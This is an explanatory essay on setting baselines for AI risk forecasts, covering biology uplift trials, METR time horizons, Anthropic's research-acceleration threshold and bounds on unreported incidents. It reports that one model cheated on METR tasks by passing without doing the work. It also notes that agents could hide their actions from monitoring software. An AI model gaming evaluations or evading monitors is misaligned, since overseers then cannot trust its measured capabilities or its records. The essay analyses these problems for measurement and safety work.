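The smaller steps give some evidence that AI helped. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked and finished the cell culture task about six days earlier. The results for these steps are not independent, however, because anyone who reached a late step had also completed the earlier ones.

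The trial also can't show what newer models or more skilled users would achieve. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. For the trial's final two weeks, participants had access to GPT-5, which OpenAI treats as High. Their low success rate doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to be cautious, because a trial with 36% power would probably miss a doubling of the odds.

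In the control group, 6.6% of participants succeeded. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, assumes a much lower rate in his GovAI model, where 1% of science graduates have the necessary skills without AI. But his figure is meant to cover people capable of a real attack, and the trial's tasks were easier than that. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, divided the work into separate tasks, and used a harmless virus that is simpler to make than influenza. The trial therefore doesn't show that his figure is too low.

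### Ratios and percentage points

A developer would have to choose a measure to quantify "meaningful" assistance, and the choice matters most when the baseline is very low or very high.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Percentage points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 11% | 10 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| 6.6% | 12.4% | 5.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 18.8% | 31.6% | 12.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
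| 55% | 65% | 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

If the share of people who can do a task rises from 1% to 11%, or from 55% to 65%, the increase is ten percentage points, or 100 more people in a group of 1,000. But the first rise multiplies the share by 11, while the second increases it by less than a fifth, so only the first would meet a twofold threshold. A rise from 1% to 2% would also meet it, though it adds only ten people in 1,000.

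Percentage points are a better measure of added risk than ratios because the number of newly capable people is the gain in points multiplied by the size of the group, as with Righetti's science graduates. Anyone setting a threshold in points therefore has to name the group. Ratios are convenient for the multiplication in the previous section, but they become unstable when few people in the control group succeed. One more success among the trial's controls would have lowered the observed ratio from 0.79 to 0.66 but changed the difference by only 1.3 points.

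The safest practice is to report each group's success rate and size. Readers can then calculate whichever measure they need, which they can't do from a ratio alone.

### A computer-based study with a large effect

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on questions and design problems at a computer, with and without AI models similar to those in the Active Site trial. They found a large uplift, with AI raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

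The study's summary describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Their success rate was about 3.4 times the control group's. The difference between the odds ratio and the ratio of success rates would be far larger at a higher baseline. If 55% of the control group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would have meant 84% with AI, only 1.5 times the control group's rate.

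The control rates in the two studies were close, at about 5% and 6.6%, so the baseline doesn't explain why one found a large effect and the other did not. The kind of task more likely explains it, since a model can answer a written question but can't handle cells for a beginner. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The computer-based study also has weaknesses. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the coding tasks. Most of the ten were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good results. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. But they also had little incentive to try hard, which could have lowered the control score more than the AI score if using a model took less effort.

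On one of the eight tests, the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues think AI didn't help because they had given both groups the published paper that contained the key method, so the controls didn't have to search for it. This explanation is uncertain, because the instructions for this test also lacked a required section and some models refused to help. If it is right, one document raised the baseline enough to remove the uplift.

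Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone averaged 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. A threshold based on a model's own score can therefore overstate what novices would achieve with the model.

### When the control group also has AI

Both studies had to keep AI away from their control groups, which meant blocking the AI summaries that now appear in ordinary web searches. If researchers left these in place, the control group would get some of the help that the trial is meant to measure. Suppose that a series of trials gave these success rates:

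| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 tools only | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary internet, including AI | 20% | 35% |
| Newest AI model | 30% | 40% |
| Uplift over 2021 tools | 20 points, or threefold | 30 points, or fourfold |
| Uplift over ordinary internet | 10 points, or 1.5-fold | 5 points, or 1.1-fold |

People with the newest model do better in the second year than in the first, but the uplift over ordinary internet use halves. A developer that used this comparison could report that its models were becoming less dangerous even as more people became able to do harm. OpenAI avoids this problem by using 2021 tools as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons names no comparison, so the same model could meet or miss it depending on what the company gave the control group.

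A fixed comparison becomes harder to carry out each year. Nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021, because today's websites include text and videos made with AI. Active Site's controls used the internet of 2025 with known AI tools blocked, and four of the 76 still reported using AI occasionally. Participants also bring what they have learned from chatbots, and everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. Earlier use of AI could raise the control group's success if people remember what they learned, or lower it if they have come to depend on help that the trial takes away.

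Uplift over 2021 tools measures how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do, while uplift over today's internet measures what one new model adds to the help already available. The fourfold ratio in the table is relative to the 10% of people who succeed without AI. Multiplying the 35% who succeed with today's internet by four would count some of AI's help twice, as in the ransomware example.

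## Dating a capability threshold from a trend

Uplift trials measure what people can do with the models of one particular year. To predict when a later model will reach a threshold, forecasters usually take the latest score as a baseline and extend its past growth. If the score doubles at regular intervals,

time to threshold = doubling time × log2(target level ÷ current level)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. Going from 10 to 80 takes three doublings, so with a doubling time of six months the wait is 18 months.

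Unlike an error in an incident rate, an error in this baseline shifts the forecast by a fixed amount of time. If the true current level is twice the assumed one, the threshold is reached one doubling time earlier than forecast, whether it is two doublings away or ten. An error in the doubling time lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasts of this kind use data from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It doesn't measure how long the model works, which is usually several times shorter.

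METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

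ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the agent's probability of success, t is the human time, and METR fits a and b separately for each model. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). At p = 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the horizon is shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's data file gives horizons of 12.0 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

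*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement of human completion time for 29% of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite and used an expert's estimate instead. Long tasks have the fewest measurements, and METR's announcement of the suite (2026) gives measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A strong model completes most of the short tasks, so its time horizon depends largely on the long ones, whose lengths are mostly estimates.

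The measured times can be wrong in either direction. METR thinks they probably overstate how long an expert would take, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. But METR leaves out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

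The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same, just as a constant detection probability cancels out of a trend in incidents. The error wouldn't cancel if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

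### From 12 hours to a working month

Suppose a forecaster sets the threshold at a 50% horizon of 167 hours, about one working month. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, so the horizon must double log2(167 ÷ 12) = 3.80 more times to reach the threshold. METR's January release gives three doubling times, each for a trend that starts in a different year.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Wait | Date reached |
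|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 747 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 497 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 337 days | January 2027 |

A 20% error in the 12-hour baseline moves these dates by roughly one to two months. If the true horizon was 14.4 hours, the three dates come 23 to 52 days earlier. If it was 9.6 hours, they come 29 to 63 days later. METR made an error of about this size for this model. It first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its calculation in March and lowered the figure to 12.0.

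The actual uncertainty is much larger than 20%. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the ends of that interval give waits of 651 and 191 days, so the date could fall between August 2026 and November 2027. That 460-day spread is wider than the 410 days between the fastest and slowest trends in the table, so a forecaster who compares doubling times but treats the 12 hours as exact leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

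The required success rate affects the date even more. At 80%, the baseline horizon is 70 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings short of a working month. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the same 131-day doubling time gives a wait of 937 days and moves the date from June 2027 to August 2028.

The doubling time also depends on which tasks METR uses. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on its previous task suite and is 131 days on the current one, although most of the models are the same. Switching suites raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one early version of GPT-4 by 57%. In this example, the switch would bring the threshold forward by 131 days without any change in the models.

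The formula assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which Nguyen and Fithian dispute. Their model allows a task's difficulty for AI to rise unevenly with the time it takes humans, and they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. From an early GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, there were 6.5 doublings, 3.1 of them below 30 minutes. The trend since 2023 may therefore overstate how fast AI will progress on long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the measured growth, and they found that above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling.

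### Newer measurements

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. A horizon of one working month is 3.26 doublings above that baseline. Counting from the model's release in April, at 131 days per doubling, the trend would again reach that threshold in June 2027, because the model was close to the trend since 2023.

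*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes a forecast that started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher soon thought this estimate was much too low. Claude Mythos Preview nearly reached it in April, well ahead of the slower trend since 2019.

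METR warns that this suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. A forecast of 167 hours is about ten times that limit, so METR can't reliably check it with this suite.

In June, METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks by getting a passing score without doing the work as intended. Metavert lists the three horizons METR calculated. The last column shows the formula's result for each.

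| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | Wait until 167 hours, at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 508 days |
| Left out | 71 hours | 161 days |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None, already passed |

METR wrote that it does "not consider any of these numbers to represent a robust measurement". Averaging them would not help, because they come from three scoring rules rather than three independent measurements. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it could have completed honestly. Leaving those runs out probably makes the horizon too long, if the model cheated mostly on tasks it could not otherwise do. Cheating affects older results too. METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

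METR published its next update on November 20. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecaster whose threshold includes choosing research directions therefore can't take the baseline from coding tasks.

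### A lower baseline on real research tasks

OpenAI's own research gives a much lower starting point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours was still below 50% in October, so three hours is a generous estimate of their 50% horizon. A working month is 5.8 doublings longer. At 131 days per doubling, agents would reach the threshold in November 2028, about 17 months later than the date based on Claude Opus 4.6.

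Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from data like these, that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. The table supports the first claim better than the second. Agents in October did better on tasks of four to eight hours (35%) than agents in March did on tasks half as long (23%), so the horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Growth at the 80% level may still have been slower, and OpenAI's figures for how long the tasks take humans are estimates, as are most of METR's for long tasks.

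METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while much of a company's work has neither. A forecaster should take the baseline from the kind of work the threshold describes, even if the data are worse.

### An expert forecast that started from an old value

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey shows how quickly a baseline can go out of date. It gave participants a current 80% horizon of 1.5 hours and asked them to forecast the value at the end of 2026. The median expert answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, only 18 minutes short of the year-end forecast.

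The experts expected growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, which is 1.18 doublings. Over the roughly eight months that remained, this implies a doubling time of about 200 days, close to METR's trend since 2019. At the same growth rate from 3.1 hours, they would have forecast 7.0 hours, so the old baseline of 1.5 hours alone halved the forecast.

The 1.5-hour figure fairly described publicly available models in February and March. METR gives the same figure in its risk report for that period, but judges that the companies' unreleased models were probably already at three to four hours. The experts' forecast for December thus described what some companies probably had in March. People who write questions about AI capabilities should specify whether they cover all models or only public ones, and give the date of the current value.

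The measured value is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours, so part of the apparent jump could be measurement error. But even if the true value was near the low end, the experts' forecast allowed for little further improvement from new models in the remaining months.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold for research

METR can measure the human scale used for time horizons, but nobody can observe the baseline for one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. The threshold is a sustained twofold acceleration of AI research attributable to AI, so the baseline is how fast research would go without AI. Anthropic's researchers use AI every day, so there is no control group like those in the biology trials.

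Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In another version of the review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers about productivity.

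Anthropic also compares its present rate of progress with its past rate. It combines many benchmark scores into one index, the AECI, and fits a line to the scores of its leading models over time:

acceleration = recent points per year ÷ earlier points per year

The trend line up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises about 13.6 points a year, so twice that pace would be about 27. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable later model, scored only one point above the line. With so few models, the estimate depends heavily on which ones the analyst includes.

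METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It judged more broadly that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build the models.

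These ratios include every cause of faster progress, while the threshold counts only acceleration from AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. That share can be converted into an AI effect in at least two ways. The first column of results adds 80% of the increase to the old pace. The second divides today's pace by the old pace plus the other 20% of the increase.

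| Total acceleration | AI effect relative to the old pace | AI effect relative to today's pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 2.06 |

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, total acceleration has to reach 2.25 for AI to double the old pace, and 2.67 for AI to double the pace that Anthropic would have today without it. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is below both figures, while the top of its interval is above both. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the report as the work of colleagues, read the evidence differently and concluded that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold already.

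The old pace is also an uncertain baseline. Infobae reports that METR warned progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 25% higher than the measured one, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to 1.5. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in part of that period. If AI made them 10% faster, the acceleration relative to a world without AI rises to 2.1. Either correction would be larger than the gap between 1.9 and 2.

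A forecaster should not draw a trend through the successive estimates, because some of the rise comes from a change in the data. Thezvi cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 from the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and then 1.9 from METR. METR explained that its figure is higher than 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

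Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated is fairly strong, but whether AI alone has doubled it depends on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI, which METR calls very uncertain.

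### What staff and code can show

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are much larger. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual researchers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

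Suppose that half of a project's time goes to experiments that AI can't speed up, and that AI makes the other half 12 times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.54 of its former time, so it runs 1.85 times as fast. A twelvefold gain for individuals and a roughly twofold gain for the company could therefore both be true, though this example doesn't show that they are.

Surveys elsewhere give lower figures. In one by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated AI's benefit.

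Output is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree with this inference, which assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the count rises without any gain in research. Even a correct estimate would measure researchers' output, not the pace of progress that the threshold refers to.

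### Measuring the baseline by experiment

A better way to measure the pace of work without AI is to have the same people work with and without it. METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers working on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The tasks without AI provided the baseline, and randomisation kept the developers from saving AI for the tasks where they expected it to help.

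Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI increased it by 19%, a result also given in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The developers had worked both with and without AI and still misjudged the difference, which is a good reason to doubt self-reported gains at AI companies. The 19% figure is not a sound baseline for late 2026, because the developers used early-2025 tools on code they already knew well.

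METR had trouble keeping the comparison fair in its follow-up, which used newer tools and more developers. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, because it had become so useful. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI cuts the time by 60% on half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 30%, but if developers submit only the tasks on which AI doesn't help, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

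The raw results, published in February 2026, suggested that AI now saved time. Developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, and METR thought the missing tasks probably made the savings look smaller than they were. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task had taken.

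An AI company could reduce the selection problem by drawing tasks at random from its full list of planned work before anyone knows which will be done without AI. It would have to accept slower work on the tasks done without AI, and the slowdown would grow as AI becomes more useful. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that such an experiment with AI researchers would be hard to organise, although METR considers it extremely informative. The experiment would still only measure how fast people complete tasks. To estimate the pace of the whole company, the forecaster would also need to know how much progress depends on computing power, data and decisions that the experiment leaves unchanged.

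## Carrying uncertainty about the baseline into the forecast

A forecast can miss for two reasons. The count varies by chance from year to year even when the rate stays the same, and the forecaster may have started from the wrong rate, because even a good experiment only estimates the baseline. Forecasts that allow only for chance are overconfident, sometimes severely.

### Chance variation and an uncertain rate

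Suppose a company knows that its agents cause 10 incidents a year on average. If incidents occur independently, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The 95% range is then 4 to 17 incidents.

Now suppose that 10 is only the company's best estimate, and that a gamma distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 describes its uncertainty. In the notation of the gamma-Poisson update, a = 4 and b = 0.4, which is roughly what someone would know after seeing four incidents in five months. To forecast next year's count, the company has to consider every rate the gamma distribution allows, and the chance variation around each. The result is called the predictive distribution. Its variance is

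variance of the count = mean rate + variance of the rate = 10 + 25 = 35

| | Rate known to be 10 | Rate uncertain, with a mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the count | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 95% range of the count | 4 to 17 | 1 to 24 |
| Chance of no incidents | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| Chance of 18 or more | 1.4% | 11% |
| Chance of 20 or more | 0.3% | 7% |

Both forecasts have the same mean, but a response team that can handle 17 incidents a year would be overwhelmed about one year in 70 under the first and one year in nine under the second.

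The two forecasts also lead to different conclusions if the company then counts 20 incidents in a year. If it was sure of its rate, it will suspect that its agents have become more dangerous. If it was unsure, the more likely explanation is that its old estimate was too low, and it updates the estimate to (4 + 20)/(0.4 + 1), or about 17 a year.

More sessions reduce the error from chance relative to the forecast, but not the error from an uncertain baseline rate. With ten times as many sessions, the company expects 100 incidents. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of 10, or 10% of the forecast, but uncertainty about the rate raises it to 51. For a widely used AI system, nearly all of the forecast error comes from uncertainty about the baseline.

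The chance that a very rare event happens at least once in a year is close to the mean of its possible rates, which can be far above the median. Righetti's 90% range for epidemics is 0.02% to 1.4%. A log-normal distribution with that range would have a median of 0.17% and a mean of 0.39%.

### Five ways to state an uncertain baseline

A probability distribution over baseline rates is the most useful for calculation, but it requires the forecaster to say how likely each rate is, which sometimes nobody can do honestly.

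| Form | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Data or well-founded judgement can weight the possible rates | Mean of 10 a year, standard deviation of 5 |
| Separate scenarios | The rate depends on an open question that will later have an answer | 4 a year if a fix works, 20 if it doesn't |
| Bounds | Many cases went unobserved, but some limits are credible | Between 50 and 5,000 incidents |
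| Range of expert views | There are few data and informed people disagree | Estimates from 2 to 18 a year |
| No estimate | Even the order of magnitude is unclear | A list of the missing data |

Touzet and colleagues describe a scale by the risk analyst Paté-Cornell that runs from naming a hazard (level 0) to a full account of the uncertainty (level 5). At level 4 the analyst draws a single curve showing the probability that harm reaches each size, which mixes random variation with ignorance. At level 5 the analyst draws a family of curves, showing how far the sources or experts differ.

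In the company's case, the level 4 answer is a 7% chance of 20 or more incidents. The level 5 answer is a chance of practically zero if the true rate is 5, 0.3% if it is 10, 12% if it is 15 and 53% if it is 20. The level 5 answer takes longer to read, but the company can see from it that finding out the true rate is worth some money.

### What an average of experts conceals

Suppose one expert expects 2 incidents a year and another expects 18. Their average is 10. A forecaster who treats 10 as the known rate gives a 57% chance of 8 to 12 incidents and a 0.3% chance of 20 or more. If instead each expert has an even chance of being right, the chance of 8 to 12 incidents falls to 4%, because neither expert thinks a count in that range is likely, and the chance of 20 or more rises to 17%.

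The type of average also matters. If one expert puts a yearly risk at 0.01% and another at 1%, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. The median does not show how far apart the answers are. The later panel on epidemics had a median of 0.3%, but the middle half of its answers covered a 200-fold range.

Averaging the inputs to a forecast can be worse than averaging the results. Suppose one expert puts the risk without AI at 0.1% and thinks AI multiplies it by ten, while another puts it at 1% and thinks AI makes no difference. Both forecast 1%. Averaging their baselines gives 0.55% and averaging their multipliers gives 5.5, so the combined forecast is about 3%, three times what either expert believes. The matching forecasts also hide a disagreement about whether AI raises the risk, and only the expert who thinks it does has good reason to restrict AI.

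Averages are still useful as best guesses, and Touzet and colleagues recommend diverse panels partly because individual biases can cancel out. But a forecaster should first calculate each expert's forecast from that expert's own baseline, then publish the individual results next to the average.

### An uncertainty factor and a rule for giving up

Mengesha and colleagues offer a simple way to attach uncertainty to a derived baseline. The analyst gives a central estimate and an uncertainty factor u, and the 95% range runs from the estimate divided by u to the estimate multiplied by u. An estimate of 4 million with a factor of 2 therefore has a range of 2 to 8 million. The formula is

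X = central estimate × e^(σZ), where σ = ln(u)/1.96

Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution, so X is log-normal and cannot be negative. The team gives no formula for choosing u, so the choice is a matter of judgement.

For chatbots and self-harm, the team used a factor of 2 for harm in each year and 1.5 for exposure. It simulated all four totals many times and sorted the results by whether exposure and harm per conversation rose or fell. The published weights are 58.6% for "mitigating" (exposure rose while harm per conversation fell), 9.8% for "escalating" (both rose) and 31.6% for unclassifiable results.

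These weights include a penalty for doubt about the direction of change. With the team's inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws, rises in 14% and stays within a 5% band of no change in the rest. The team subtracts the share of draws in which harm rises from the share in which it falls, which leaves about 69%. It then does the same for exposure and multiplies the two results. Only that product counts as classifiable. Reading 58.6% as the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore understates the simulation's figure of about 82%.

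Larger factors soon remove the result. The last two rows apply the team's formulas to other factors.

| Factor for harm | Factor for exposure | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 2 | About 54% |
| 10 | 10 | About 90% |

A factor of 10 in each direction spans two orders of magnitude, and Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the range is wider than that. For example, they gave none for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition in the United States. Fewer than ten cases are known each year, while seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over several years, and no source showed where the true figure lay between these numbers.

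The limit works well for the self-harm question, where the change to be detected was less than twofold, but it would be too strict for a very large change. If harm per conversation had risen a hundredfold, about 97% of draws would show a rise even with factors of 10. The team's own rule of thumb, that the change should be at least as large as the uncertainty, works better in both cases than a fixed cut-off.

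When an analyst declines to give an estimate, people who need a number may treat the missing estimate as zero. The analyst can often still give bounds.

### Bounds for incidents that nobody reported

Economists call this approach partial identification. The analyst makes only assumptions that are easy to defend and accepts whatever range follows from them. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied it early in the pandemic, when few people had been tested and those few were mostly ill. They split the infected population into three groups:

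infections = positive tests + infected people who tested negative + infected people never tested

People who had tested positive for COVID-19 were on record. The researchers assumed that between 10% and 40% of those who had tested negative were infected. The main difficulty was the untested group, because only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test by April 6, 2020. With no assumption about the other 99.5%, the infection rate could have been almost anything.

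Manski and Molinari therefore assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was reasonable while doctors mainly tested people with symptoms. This put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7% in Illinois, 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy. These ranges were too wide to be much help in planning hospital beds, but they did show that at most 8.6% of infected Italians had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

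The same reasoning applies to AI incidents. Suppose a company's software flags 10,000 of one million agent sessions, and staff review the flagged sessions and find 50 incidents, a rate of 0.5%. If the incident rate is no higher in unflagged sessions than in flagged ones, the total lies between 50 and 5,000. If reviewers may have missed incidents in up to 0.5% of the sessions they cleared, the upper bound rises to about 10,000.

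*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) narrows the range by also bounding how selective the testing was. Its bounds on the share of infected people who died excluded values as low as flu's, which some people were suggesting at the time. If the company could show that flagged sessions are at least ten times as likely to contain an incident as unflagged ones, its upper bound would fall from 5,000 to about 545.

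A random sample needs no such assumption. If staff reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and found no incidents, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on the rate among unflagged sessions, and of about 1,040 on the total. These limits depend on reviewers recognising an incident when they see one.

The assumption about unflagged sessions can fail for AI agents in a way it rarely would for a virus, because an agent might hide its actions from the monitoring software. The unflagged sessions would then be worse than the flagged ones. Anthropic's January intrusion also came from test sessions that its first review had left out.

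Bounds apply to trends as well as totals. Complaints to the FBI about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media rose from about 42,000 in 2024 to 62,000 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to an official body, though its surveys date from 2005 to 2017. If the true share was between 4% and 6% each year, the change in the number of victims could be anywhere from a 2% fall to a 121% rise. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend such bounds for AI incident databases and note that they widen as the unreported share grows.

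### Combining several uncertain factors

Most forecasts multiply several uncertain numbers, such as exposure, the incident rate and the effect of a new model. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values to get an expected count, and then draws a count from a Poisson distribution with that mean. It repeats these steps thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting counts form the forecast range.

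The simulation can't add information to its inputs, and its results depend heavily on whether the factors are related. Suppose a forecast of six incidents is the product of four factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2. If the four are log-normal, their correlation determines the range for the expected count.

| Correlation between each pair of factors | Combined uncertainty factor | Range around 6 |
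|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.5 to 24 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.7 to 54 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.4 to 96 |

When the errors in a forecast's factors are independent, an overestimate of one tends to offset an underestimate of another. If a hidden cause makes all the errors run in the same direction, they don't offset each other, and a forecaster who assumed independence will report a range that is far too narrow.

Correlation can also change the average. Srivastava and Sah split expected loss into the probability that a system fails, the probability that the failure gets past human controls, and the size of the loss. In one example, a lender's AI handles 1,000 applications a month, and 85% of its failures take effect under full automation, compared with 15% when people review the decisions. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether the lender is careful, with a 1% failure rate and human review, or careless, with a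 5% failure rate and full automation. If the two are equally likely, the expected number of failures that take effect is 22 a month. Multiplying the 1,000 applications by the average failure rate (3%) and the average share of failures that take effect (50%) gives only 15.

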